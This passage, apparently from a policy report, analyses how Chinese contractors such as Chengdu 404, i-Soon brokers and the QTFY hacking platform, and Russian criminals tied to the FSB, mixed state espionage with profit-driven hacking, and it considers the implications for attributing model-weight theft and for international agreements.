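In December 2014, somebody added a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return, to the installers of three online games including *League of Legends*. The analysts attribute this only to APT41 "or a close affiliate". They are more confident that APT41 tampered with an update in July 2017 from NetSarang, which makes server software used by hundreds of businesses. Part of that malware had the same underlying code as a program the group had planted at an American game studio a year earlier. In 2018 more than 50,000 computers installed a malicious update for ASUS machines, but the malware was set to fetch its second stage on only about 600 of them. The analysts could tie only the second stage to APT41, and thought its likely targets were in the game industry. The hackers had learned this method while stealing from game companies, and could now use it for spying as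 well as against game companies.

This complicates the question of who chose the target. The hackers may have picked a game studio for their own profit, and a state organ may have picked a later victim, but the second intrusion relied on skills, certificates and perhaps access from the first. Similarly, a thief who broke into an AI company to mine cryptocurrency on its chips might come across model weights, which the thief could then offer to a government.

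### The American charges

In September 2020 US prosecutors announced three indictments, which are formal accusations by a grand jury. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*, five Chinese hackers had broken into more than 100 companies and other organisations, and two Malaysian businessmen had helped some of the hackers profit from attacks on game companies. The department said security researchers had tracked the intrusions under several names, including APT41.

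Three of the accused ran Chengdu 404, a company in the same city as i-Soon's research office. Qian Chuan was its president, Jiang Lizhi its technical vice president and Fu Qiang its big data manager. Chengdu 404 described itself as a network security company and listed the police and the military among its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jiang Lizhi* (2020). The other two Chinese defendants, Zhang Haoran and Tan Dailin, had worked with Jiang years earlier at another company, which advertised an "offensive hacking group" and government clients.

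The charges against Zhang and Tan bear on whether the analysts had mixed up two teams. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhang Haoran* (2019) describes two conspiracies, one against technology companies from 2011 and another against game companies from 2014. It calls the second "another way to make money". The conspiracies used many of the same servers and malware, and Zhang and Tan allegedly took part in both. If that is right, at least two people did both kinds of hacking. They also allegedly used their access to sabotage rival groups running the same fraud. The department alleges that the Malaysians, Wong Ong Hua and Ling Yang Ching, took part in a scheme to sell the stolen game goods between 2014 and 2018. Malaysian police arrested them two days before the announcement.

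None of the five defendants appears to be the Zhang Xuguang named in the forum advertisements. That Zhang claimed to be 16 in 2005, which would make him about four years younger than Zhang Haoran, who was 35 in 2020. APT41 as analysts define it probably includes people whom prosecutors have never charged, so "APT41" and "Chengdu 404" should not be used as synonyms.

### What Chengdu 404 allegedly did for money

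The U.S. Department of Justice quotes private messages in which Jiang and an unnamed colleague discuss their sideline. Starting in 2015, the group broke into a European communications company and used its customers' accounts to enter their networks. The victims included a maker of high-end computer hardware and, in May 2018, an American medical research organisation. Jiang used the same access for cryptojacking, which means secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In December 2017 Jiang reported that mining had started on a network in Singapore with over 7,000 computers, and hoped to reach about 10,000.

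The prosecutors do not name the European company, but it was probably TeamViewer, a German maker of remote-access software. Mandiant independently saw APT41 use TeamViewer to enter a health-care company in May 2018 and install the same malware that the indictment mentions, so Mandiant and the prosecutors seem to have found the same intrusion.

In the messages, Jiang recommended French and Italian companies but found the time difference "a bit troublesome", because night in China fell during their working day. So Jiang did some of this work at night and preferred victims who were not at their desks. The late hours may therefore reflect both moonlighting and a choice to work while victims were away.

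When they hacked into a hotel company, Jiang's colleague suggested looking up check-in records, remarking that the guests were "all rich people". Jiang imagined sending them blackmail emails. APT41 had taken the same kind of data from the hotel where the Chinese officials were to stay. Both blackmailers and intelligence services can use a guest list, so the theft alone does not show which of them wanted it.

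Ransomware attacks followed in 2020. The victims included a charity that fights poverty, a property company in Ohio and an energy company in Taiwan, where the attack disrupted payment systems. Glyer, Perez and colleagues (2020) report in *This Is Not a Test* that APT41 tried to exploit flaws in widely used products at more than 75 of their company's customers between 20 January and 11 March, in one of the broadest campaigns they had recently seen from a Chinese espionage group. One of the products was Zoho's ManageEngine Desktop Central. Prosecutors say that the hackers used a flaw in that program to enter the charity and the property company on 8 March, and encrypted their files later that month. A defender who recognised APT41 on 8 March would reasonably have expected espionage rather than ransomware.

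Chengdu 404 also had a searchable database of social media data called SonarX. Qian kept the results of searches on Hong Kong democracy activists, a Tibetan monk, and a US-funded broadcaster that reports on Uyghurs. The police or the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would be natural customers. Yet prosecutors describe the purpose of the whole conspiracy as commercial success for the company and personal gain for its members. A contractor that spies for the state also does so for money, so a profit motive alone doesn't make a hacker non-state.

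### The boast, and what prosecutors left out

The most direct evidence of official protection comes from a conversation in June 2012. An associate of Jiang's, also a hacker, was worried about the police. Jiang advised the associate not to "touch domestic stuff anymore" and claimed to be "very close" with the "GA". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two agreed that this relationship protected Jiang, even from the police, "unless something very big happens".

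Prosecutors say "GA" meant the MSS, but the letters fit both *guo'an* (state security) and *gong'an* (public security), and "Gong A" earlier in the same paragraph refers to the Ministry of Public Security (MPS). The prosecutors' reading makes sense if Jiang was describing a patron who could keep the police away, but Jiang may have meant friends in the police. The conversation also took place two years before the charged conspiracy began, and Jiang may have been exaggerating to impress a colleague. Even if Jiang had real protection in 2012, he could have lost it by 2020.

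The Record's *U.S. Ramps Up Pressure on Chinese Hackers With New Charges* noted that prosecutors stopped short of alleging that the group worked for Beijing, although details in the indictments suggested tacit approval. Prosecutors did make that allegation in another case from 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* named the provincial state security department involved and alleged that the two hackers also hacked for personal profit. Prosecutors probably either lacked comparable evidence about Chengdu 404 or did not want to reveal it. The China Project's *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with ‘tacit’ state support* (2020) explained that security companies had also failed to prove that APT41's members worked for Beijing, partly because a spy agency would have had no reason to attack some of the victims.

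### Chengdu 404 against i-Soon

Chengdu 404 and i-Soon were competitors that also worked together, according to the Associated Press. Their technical connections may go back further. In 2012 and 2013, Qian worked with other hackers on Treadstone, a program for controlling Winnti malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that i-Soon's leaked documents appear to show it marketing the same program. An analyst who saw Treadstone in an intrusion could not have been sure which company, if either, was responsible.

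Chengdu 404 sued i-Soon over a software development contract, according to Krebs on Security, which drew on an account that the analyst Mei Danowski published in October 2023. The disputed software may have been legal. But the lawsuit suggests that the two companies were real businesses with separate interests, since two branches of an intelligence service would have had other ways to settle a contract dispute. Chengdu 404 was also willing to go to a Chinese court under its own name.

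### Did the authorities know?

Mandiant offered three explanations for how APT41 could steal for itself for so many years. Officials may have protected the hackers, known about the crimes and overlooked them, or failed to notice them. Fraser also asked in The CyberWire's interview whether the government knew that people were using espionage tools for private jobs and, if so, whether it minded.

If officials protected the hackers, there should be evidence that somebody intervened, for instance an intelligence officer who stopped a police inquiry or told local police to leave a hacker alone. Jiang's boast suggests this kind of protection, but nobody has published a message from an official or a closed police file. If officials overlooked the crimes, there should be complaints from victims or requests from foreign police that reached the right office and led to nothing. If the hackers were evading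 the authorities, they would have hidden from the Chinese police as carefully as from their victims, and would have been in danger once exposed.

The last explanation, evasion, is much harder to believe for the years after the American charges. From September 2020, Chinese authorities had the names and ages of five suspects and the name of an employer with a registered office. They may have rejected the American evidence as false, but they must have known about the accusation. No Chinese prosecution of the five has become public. Evasion remains plausible for the period before 2019, when hardly anyone outside the security industry had heard of the group.

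Announcing the charges, Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen accused the Communist Party of making China safe for cybercriminals who attack foreigners and steal intellectual property useful to China. Jiang's advice about "domestic stuff" fits that accusation, but some of the stolen certificates came from companies in China, including Shanda Games. Merrigan, in *Blurred Lines Between State and Non-State Actors*, points out that APT41 attacked games with many Chinese players, and that another group with alleged ties to the MSS, APT17, circulated a price list of data taken from Chinese targets. Either the hackers ignored the rule against domestic victims, or officials tolerated more than Rosen suggested.

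Officials would have had a reason to tolerate it. Skilled hackers can earn more in private companies than in government service, and Merrigan suggests that Beijing may accept some crime in order to use their talent. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Cybercrime Moonlighting*, two academics say that such private income helps to subsidise a state's hacking capacity. A ministry can pay its contractors less if it lets them steal on the side. This doesn't prove that any official reasoned this way, and officials could have overlooked the crimes without ever deciding to.

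What a non-state pact could achieve depends on which explanation is right. If intelligence officers protect moonlighters, China's leaders would have to discipline their own service. If the police ignore the moonlighting, a clear order to make arrests might be enough. If the hackers are evading detection, China would need technical evidence from foreign victims, so a channel for sharing it would be more useful than a promise.

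### Pandemic relief and later operations

In December 2022, NBC News reported that the US Secret Service had attributed the theft of at least $20 million in American pandemic relief to APT41. The money included unemployment benefits and loans for small businesses. Because it came from public funds, the case revived the argument over what Beijing knew. Small fraudulent claims have little intelligence value, which suggests the motive was private gain, although the personal data needed to file them could interest a spy. The attribution does not establish whether the Chinese government ordered the fraud, allowed it or was unaware of it until it was reported.

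In July 2024, KPMG (2024) still described APT41 as a group that both spied and sought profit, with new tools and a renewed focus on video games. KPMG's examples, source code theft and virtual currency manipulation, are the same as those in the 2019 study, so they are weak evidence that the thefts were still going on.

APT41's best-known operations of 2025 look like espionage. In May, Google reported that the group had used a hacked government website to spread malware that received commands through Google Calendar entries. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an email sent in July in the name of John Moolenaar, the chair of the US House committee on competition with China. The email went to trade groups, law firms and government agencies shortly before US-China trade talks, and it carried spyware that analysts traced to APT41.

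The moonlighting may not have stopped, because a game studio that loses virtual currency may never tell anyone. Attacks on a government or a congressional committee are easier to track because they attract investigators and headlines.

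## Freelancers, a data broker and the QTFY hacking platform

i-Soon and Chengdu 404 each employed hackers and found customers for them. Others in the same market do only part of the job. Zhou Shuai, the former i-Soon consultant, allegedly sold data that Yin Kecheng and other hackers had stolen. A company in Nanjing supplied equipment: its hackers, a group known as QTFY, ran a platform that several customers could use. Anyone who traces an intrusion back through such people may find only a middleman or a supplier, and not the organisation that wanted the information.

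### A hacker and a broker

An American grand jury charged Yin in 2018 with breaking into three US defence contractors and two think tanks between 2013 and 2015. A second indictment, in 2023, charged Yin and Zhou over intrusions from 2018 to 2020. Prosecutors kept the cases secret until March 2025, when the Justice Department (2025) also published an FBI agent's sworn affidavit. The agent only had to show a judge probable cause to seize some of the pair's internet infrastructure, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

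According to the affidavit, Yin broke into networks and copied data, and Zhou "brokered" what Yin and others had stolen to buyers in China. One of the buyers was i-Soon, which sold mainly to the MSS and the MPS. A stolen file could therefore pass from Yin to Zhou to i-Soon, and then to a local police or intelligence office. The affidavit doesn't trace any particular file along that route or give prices. But if sales did work this way, Yin and the office that received the data might not have known each other's identity.

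Zhou also sold access to hacked networks, which lets buyers choose what to take. According to The Record, the US Treasury Department says Zhou has sold both data and access since at least 2018, and that the two men's victims include technology companies and a defence contractor. The department also says Zhou is the majority owner of a security company, Shanghai Heiying, and has employed Yin and several other hackers. The word "freelancer" is therefore a little misleading, because Yin may have been an employee of a small contractor, at least for a time, with Zhou running the business and handling sales.

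The affidavit quotes Scott Henderson's 2007 book *The Dark Visitor*, which names Zhou as a member of the Green Army, the patriotic hacking group to which i-Soon's founder also belonged. According to the book, Zhou introduced the group to an investor from Beijing who persuaded its leaders to go into business. A data broker mostly needs to know buyers and sellers, and Zhou had known some of them since the late 1990s.

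### Was Yin working for the state?

The FBI agent calls Yin's hacking "organized" and "profit-oriented", based partly on messages Yin sent in 2013 about stealing technical data from defence contractors. In one, Yin wrote of needing a successful intrusion to satisfy a "boss". In another, Yin discussed buying malware from other "offices" and trading material with them. The agent doesn't identify the boss, but thinks the messages fit a type of Chinese company that claims to do network security but actually hacks for money.

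As with Chengdu 404, the profit motive doesn't show that Yin was independent of the government. The affidavit contains little about who wanted the results, but the most obvious user of an American contractor's technical data is a military or an arms manufacturer.

The affidavit also doesn't name a customer for the most prominent intrusion that the FBI attributes to Yin. Between September and December 2024, somebody used a key stolen from a software supplier to enter workstations at the US Treasury Department and read unclassified documents. The FBI found that the intruder had rented servers through an account at a hosting company. The money for that account and two older ones came from the same source, which led to an account in Yin's name, with Yin's email address and phone number. This is fairly strong evidence about who rented the servers, but it doesn't show whether the intruder had a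 customer.

Other American statements tie the hacking more closely to the state. The Treasury told Congress in December 2024 that the intruder was state-sponsored, and when it sanctioned Yin the following month, it described Yin as affiliated with the MSS. The Justice Department said in its March announcement, preserved by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, that the freelancers and i-Soon's employees hacked at the direction of the two ministries as well as on their own initiative. Sue Bai, then head of the department's National Security Division, accused Chinese agents of "directing and fostering" the attacks, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). Directing an attack involves choosing the target, but an officer can foster attacks just by being known to buy stolen data.

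Sanctions on Zhou and Shanghai Heiying followed in March 2025. The State Department also offered up to $2 million each for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Zhou and Yin. Those rewards came from its programme against transnational organised crime. The reward of up to $10 million in the i-Soon case came from a different programme, which Security Affairs describes as seeking people who conduct state-sponsored cyberattacks. The department may have chosen the programmes for administrative reasons, but on the same day it treated i-Soon's staff as state hackers and i-Soon's suppliers as organised criminals.

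China rejects all of these accusations. Its foreign ministry called the one about the Treasury intrusion groundless, and the embassy's "smear" remark also applied to the charges against Zhou and Yin.

The technical labels don't resolve the matter either. The affidavit lists four names analysts use for the hacking, including APT27 and Silk Typhoon, which is Microsoft's current name for a group it used to call Hafnium. SentinelOne's *China's Covert Capabilities* examined companies that US indictments have linked to Hafnium and found that they owned hacking tools nobody had seen the group use. One company had patented software for remotely recovering files from Apple computers. A label based on observed intrusions may therefore cover only some of what a company does, and the rest may be tracked under another label or go unnoticed.

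### What the QTFY platform supplied

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized three internet domains belonging to QTFY, a hacking group named after an abbreviation its members used for themselves and their tools. Its members work for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private company founded in 2018. The main public source is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and the CNMF (a military unit that conducts cyber operations).

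Lumen, an American telecoms company that had tracked the platform for a year, calls its operator a "quartermaster", after the officer who issues an army's supplies. QTFY's supplies came in three parts.

The first was a scanner called QScan. A central server assigned tasks to rented computers, most of them outside China. These computers probed other people's systems and sent the results to a database. QScan could also attempt break-ins, using a library of more than 200 exploits. On one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. When somebody discovered a new flaw in a product, QTFY could check the database for organisations that used that product instead of searching for them.

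QTFY also controlled botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. QScan found home routers, cameras and other connected equipment with weak security, and QTFY took them over without their owners' knowledge. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the group had exploited devices in more than 130 countries, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*.

The last part was QTRouter, which disguised where an attack came from. Customers received a physical router that QTFY had already set up. After logging in, they could send their traffic through one or more intermediate machines, so that the victim saw a connection from, say, a house in the same city. Some of these machines were hijacked devices, some were rented servers, and others belonged to paid services that people in China use to get around internet censorship. Lumen found that QTFY had bought expensive subscriptions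 to one such service, which mixed the hackers' traffic with that of thousands of people streaming video.

### What QTFY broke into

The FBI, NSA and CNMF trace the hacking back to May 2018, when QTFY scanned the US Department of Energy and failed to get in. Later targets included an election system, a children's hospital, a semiconductor company and a water district. The customer is hard to infer from these targets, because an automated internet scan for one vulnerable product also finds organizations that would be odd targets for an intelligence service, such as a children's hospital.

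Two operations in 2024 were more successful. In May, QTFY exploited a flaw in a Check Point security product and took data from more than 300 organisations in the United States and elsewhere, including defence contractors and universities. According to a detailed account of the FBI's affidavit by The Bureau, a Canadian news site, this happened only days after the flaw became public, and the hackers took configuration files and account information. Such data is mostly useful for breaking in again, so QTFY could have used it or sold it.

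In September, QTFY hacked three of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices. It used zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, against an Ivanti product. According to the joint advisory, the attacks came directly after a Chinese exercise in which companies attack and defend the country's own critical infrastructure. QTFY regularly plays the attacker in these exercises. The American agencies may suspect that QTFY acquired or tested the exploits there, though they don't say so.

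Early reports overstated the damage. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that QTFY had penetrated networks at the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Justice Department, among others. The Justice Department's press release had called these agencies victims. The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* explains that the department changed the word to "targets" because the affidavit had not alleged that the hackers got into all of them. The correction did not affect the reported intrusions at the laboratories and health agencies. The attempt on the Senate in March 2026 and a scan of an election system in June both failed.

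### Who the customers were

The Justice Department named the MSS and the PLA as paying clients. Some of the hackers had served in the PLA and used their old contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. The Bureau reports that the affidavit relies on MSS payments to Nanjing Xinjiuwei as evidence that the company hacked for Beijing. Payments are better evidence than a resemblance between two pieces of malware, but a payment to a company with several products doesn't show which intrusion, if any, the money was for.

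Press reports differ on whether QTFY had customers other than the MSS and the PLA. The Hacker News names only those two, while The Record adds that the FBI said QTFY had unspecified customers outside the Chinese government. The joint advisory supports The Record. It says QTFY's members bought and sold exploits and access to victims' networks through freelance brokers, and it lists nine organisations that had business relationships with the company as of June 2026. Two are MSS units, one of which also had contracts with i-Soon in 2019. Another is the Jilin branch of a national centre that tests software for vulnerabilities. A fourth is an environmental office in Hunan province, and the agencies do not explain why it dealt with QTFY. The other five are private companies.

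So QTFY did business outside the state, but some of that business may have been state work that reached it through subcontracts. A "business relationship" could mean that a company bought QTFY's services or that it gave QTFY work, and at least two of the five companies had bid for projects at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA. The advisory doesn't describe any company using the platform for its own purposes. It also doesn't list a PLA unit among the nine, so the claim that the PLA was a direct customer rests on the Justice Department's account.

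According to The Bureau, Nanjing Xinjiuwei ran its own operations on the platform and sold access to other operators. Leatherman said it also sold stolen data. It could therefore hack to order, steal data in the hope of finding a buyer, or rent the platform to customers who did their own hacking. The FBI, NSA and CNMF concluded that both QTFY's staff and Chinese government personnel had used QTRouter in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan. They based this on unique user agent strings, the short texts that programs send to identify themselves, coming from internet addresses in China.

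Neither The Record nor Kapko quotes a Chinese response to the QTFY accusations, so Beijing's general denials in the i-Soon case are the closest substitute.

### Why shared tools hide their users

A shared platform undermines the kind of clustering that produced the label APT41. Unrelated customers can look like one group because they attack from the same addresses, while a customer who rents from two suppliers can look like two groups. The supplier's own hacking also looks much like its customers', and if supplier and customers route their traffic through a commercial service, some of the connections from those addresses are innocent.

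Suppose state organs carry out 90% of the intrusions that pass through a platform, and private customers carry out the rest. If investigators trace a theft to that platform and know nothing else, they should put the chance of a state thief at 90%. That might be good enough for an intelligence estimate, but it is a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking an agreement, because one such accusation in ten would be wrong. Nobody outside Nanjing knows the real proportion, so investigators can't calculate the actual odds. A government can always suggest that a private customer was responsible, and sometimes this will be true.

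It is also less clear who chooses the targets. Lumen observed that most of the important sectors QScan had probed later received connections through the disguised network. The supplier may have drawn up a list of weak systems and let customers pick from it, in which case both had a part in the choice. Lumen also thinks customers could use the scanner and the disguised network separately, so this pattern won't appear every time.

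A thief could use a platform like this to move model weights. A home internet connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days to relay a one-terabyte file, but the thief could split the file among many devices or use the faster commercial lines. The laboratory might notice the data leaving, but the data would be going to dozens of ordinary-looking addresses, perhaps in the laboratory's own country. Blocking them one by one would do little good because the addresses keep changing.

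Centralisation does help investigators, because every QTRouter device had to log in to the same few servers. Whoever controlled or watched those servers could learn a good deal about all the customers at once. Lumen used this to connect the platform's administrators to Nanjing, although it warns that an internet address can't prove where somebody is. The company itself may have known which customer was using which route. If it kept records, the Chinese authorities could demand them and quickly learn what might take the FBI years to find out. But they may not want to, since the MSS was one of QTFY's customers.

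### After the seizure

QTFY's programmers had written the three domains into QScan and QTRouter, so both stopped working when the FBI took over the domains. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts QTFY's network as the third serving Chinese state espionage that the United States had disrupted since December 2023. American officials had also attributed the second, Raptor Train, to a Chinese technology company. Uren expects such networks to come back. After the first disruption, a sister network more than doubled in size.

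A domain seizure leaves the operators free to replace what they lost. QTFY had registered two of the three seized domains for $85.70 and $43.83, according to The Bureau. Putting new addresses on routers that customers already have may take longer, but the company still has its staff, its contacts and, unless the FBI seized that too, nearly a decade of scanning data.

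## Russian criminals and the security service that used them

The Chinese offices mostly paid their hackers in money, but in two prominent Russian cases the leading hackers seem to have received safety from arrest instead. The hackers in these cases were career criminals, though Russia also has commercial suppliers such as Operation Zero, a company that buys and resells exploits. The agency most involved was the Federal Security Service (FSB), which could either recruit hackers or arrest them because it handles both intelligence and law enforcement inside Russia.

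### The Yahoo theft

In March 2017 US prosecutors charged four people with breaking into Yahoo and into accounts at other companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* identifies two of them as FSB officers. Dmitry Dokuchaev worked in the FSB's Center for Information Security, or Center 18. His superior, Igor Sushchin, worked undercover as head of information security at a Russian investment bank. The other two were Alexsey Belan, a Russian hacker, and Karim Baratov, a 22-year-old in Canada who broke into email accounts for paying customers.

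Belan was already a fugitive. American grand juries had indicted him twice over intrusions at online retailers. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. The next month Interpol issued a Red Notice asking its members, including Russia, to detain him. Prosecutors allege that Dokuchaev and Sushchin put him to work instead of detaining him.

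In late 2014 Belan allegedly copied at least part of Yahoo's user database, which covered more than 500 million accounts. It held names, phone numbers, recovery addresses and the data needed to forge login cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser to keep a user logged in. Anyone who can forge one can open the account without a password. Belan also got into Yahoo's internal account management tool, which helped the group find particular people. The group used forged cookies to open at least 6,500 accounts, including those of Russian journalists, Russian and American officials, and employees of a Swiss bitcoin company and an American airline.

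Belan used the same access to make money. He searched emails for credit card and gift card numbers, redirected some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions, and helped a spam campaign steal the contacts from more than 30 million accounts. That is over 4,000 times as many as the group opened with forged cookies. An investigator who looked only at the number of accounts would probably have mistaken the operation for ordinary fraud.

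APT41's hackers also mixed spying with theft, but any claim that someone in government protected them is a guess. In the Yahoo case, prosecutors name the protectors and describe one intrusion that served both purposes. The definition in Resolution 1540 depends on the activity, so it would treat reading the journalists' email as a state act and the spam as a non-state one, even though both came from the same intrusion. Likewise, if a criminal stole model weights on an officer's instructions and sold a second copy privately, the theft would be a state act and the sale a non-state one.

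The Justice Department says the officers paid criminal hackers, but the only specific payments it describes went to Baratov. Belan got his freedom and, allegedly, inside information about the FSB's hacking investigations and its methods for identifying hackers. Center 18, Dokuchaev's unit, was also the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime, so it would probably have received any FBI request for help finding the Yahoo intruder. A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would carry a similar risk, because a laboratory's report could reach the people who ordered the theft.

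### Baratov, who could be arrested

When a target used a provider other than Yahoo, the officers turned to Baratov. They sometimes found the address in Yahoo's stolen database, where the user had listed a Gmail account as a backup. They assigned Baratov more than 80 accounts and paid him for the passwords.

Baratov did not have Belan's protection. Canadian police arrested him on 14 March 2017, a week after the American request. He pleaded guilty that November, and in May 2018 a judge in San Francisco sentenced him to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, which took all his remaining assets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced*, Baratov admitted hacking more than 11,000 accounts since 2010. The FSB accounted for less than 1% of his hacking business.

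Prosecutors said Baratov hadn't known that his customer was a spy agency. A freelancer can therefore carry out part of a state operation and be unable to tell the police that a state was involved, even in a full confession. Baratov's guilty plea supports the account of his role, while the allegations about Belan rest on the indictment. eWeek reported that Russia was already holding Dokuchaev, the security service officer, in connection with a treason case when the charges appeared.

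### Evil Corp

Evil Corp grew out of a family-centred crime group in Moscow. *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), from Britain's National Crime Agency, says the group formally began in 2014 and extorted at least $300 million from victims including hospitals and governments. The agency investigated Evil Corp with American and Australian police.

Evil Corp first became notorious for robbing banks and their customers. Its Dridex malware infected computers and collected people's bank login details. FinCEN's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware* puts the thefts at more than $100 million, with stolen logins from hundreds of financial institutions in over 40 countries. The group also developed ransomware, beginning with BitPaymer.

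In December 2019 the United States sanctioned Evil Corp, charged its leader, Maksim Yakubets, and offered $5 million for information leading to his capture or conviction. The US Treasury Department said Yakubets also worked for the FSB and, as of 2017, had been directed to work on state projects, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Group ‘Evil Corp’ Over $100 Million Hack* (2019). The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy* adds that the United States accused him of using his access to victims' computers to obtain confidential documents for the FSB. A bank thief can do this easily, since a computer infected to steal a banking password may also contain files of interest to a spy.

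The Record's article is about Eduard Benderskiy, Yakubets's father-in-law and a former high-ranking FSB official. The National Crime Agency calls him a key enabler of the group's relationship with Russia's intelligence services. It says that before 2019 those services tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. After the American charges, Benderskiy allegedly provided senior members with security and made sure Russian authorities left them alone. Britain called this "political and physical protection" in its formal reasons for sanctioning him, which appear in a notice from the Government of Jersey (2024).

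The evidence for the family tie and the bank thefts is much better than the evidence for the espionage. British, American and Australian investigators all confirm the family tie, and the thefts left victims in dozens of countries. The National Crime Agency said Yakubets had worked with the FSB and with Russia's foreign and military intelligence services, but teiss noted that the agency gave no further details of the operations against NATO allies. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Evil Corp did a great deal for the state or only a few small favours.

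The marriage also makes it less clear that the gang received protection in exchange for its work, because Benderskiy had a reason to protect his son-in-law even if the gang did nothing for Russian intelligence. The agency dates the tasking it describes to before 2019 and most of the protection to afterwards. Western officials told The Record that the case was exceptional, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many Russian gangs work for the state. Benderskiy holds no official position, according to the Treasury text in Crowdfund Insider's *Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control Sanctions Cybercriminals Evil Corp* (2024), so Moscow could respond to another government's complaint by saying that a private citizen had helped a relative.

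Evil Corp was protected at home, but the 2019 sanctions made it illegal for American victims to pay it ransoms, and the National Crime Agency says that year's measures made payments harder to obtain. Some members released ransomware under new names, including WastedLocker and Hades, while others rented programs from rival gangs. Investigators identified Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, as an affiliate of LockBit, a ransomware service whose customers carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. A company attacked with LockBit could therefore have been dealing with a member of a gang with ties to Russian intelligence, and would have had no way to know.

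### What each side gets

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so Russian hackers get this protection without having to earn it. Many countries, including China, have a similar rule. The real favour is that Russia doesn't prosecute the hackers itself, although it could. The Record notes that the FSB formally has no power to investigate crimes committed abroad, which gives its officers an excuse not to act. Hackers with better connections may also get bodyguards, or be warned about investigations, as Belan allegedly was.

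In return, the services can get stolen documents, access to foreign networks and hackers whose work they can deny. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, gives examples from the leaked chats of Conti, a large ransomware gang. One senior member, "Professor", discussed "paying" contacts in the foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19. The analysts couldn't tell whether Professor was an informant or was bribing them to avoid arrest. Conti also broke into Academi, an American military contractor, in July 2020, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files, though it is unclear whether anyone had asked for them. Conti may have hacked on speculation, as i-Soon did, but it could afford to give the results away.

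Recorded Future thinks Russian cybercriminals most likely pay security services for protection, and that the services also call on them for data or attacks. But a bribe goes to an officer rather than the state, and the officer may have no authority to sell protection. Russia imprisoned one security officer for taking hackers' money. Messieh (2024), in *Take the bribe but watch your back*, interprets the prison sentence as a way to maintain a protection racket that the Kremlin wants to keep, not as a crackdown on cybercrime. It could also have been an ordinary corruption case or the result of a quarrel between officials. Under any of these explanations, a hacker who seemed to have state protection may only have had a deal with one officer.

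### The REvil arrests

The best evidence that Russia had no general policy of protecting criminal hackers is its arrest of 14 suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil in January 2022. The gang had attacked thousands of companies the previous year through Kaseya, a Florida software supplier. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* says the Russians acted on American information. US President Joe Biden had asked Russian President Vladimir Putin to act against such criminals, and the raids suggest that Russian police could find them once Russia's leaders wanted them found.

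Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation stalled. Only eight of the 14 came to trial, on charges of trading in stolen payment card data, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). The charges over attacks on foreign companies did not proceed. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg convicted four of the men, two of them also for using and distributing malware (Paganini, 2024, *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering*). The four received sentences of between four and a half and about six years.

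The other four admitted guilt and received five years each in June 2025, but were released because their time in custody already covered the sentence. They had been held for nearly three and a half years, and Russian law generally counts a day in pretrial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony. The court also confiscated cars and more than $1 million in cash.

Russia punished the eight REvil hackers for a fraud whose victims were mostly American, and all eight spent years in detention. It never tried them for the ransomware attacks that had prompted Biden's request. Recorded Future describes their sentences as suspended and cites them as a sign of leniency. That is too strong given their years in detention, though an American court gave another REvil hacker, Yaroslav Vasinsky, 13 years.

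### How selective the protection is

Recorded Future argues that Russia has become a "managed market", in which a criminal's safety depends on usefulness to the state. It mainly compares Conti with Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered money for criminals. About a week after American and European authorities seized Cryptex's infrastructure in September 2024, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests connected with the exchange and a related payment service. The analysts doubt that anybody could prepare such a large operation in a week, and infer that the authorities had been watching for some time. But they had seen no Russian action against four people linked to Conti and its sister group Trickbot whom Germany had put on Europe's most-wanted list in 2025. Money launderers probably had less to offer an intelligence service than Conti did.

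This theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because a hacker who is arrested can be called expendable and one who isn't can be called useful. Police detained some lesser Conti members, which Recorded Future regards mostly as harassment. Rivalry between agencies could explain these detentions equally well. Some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic but that the police were on the Americans' side.

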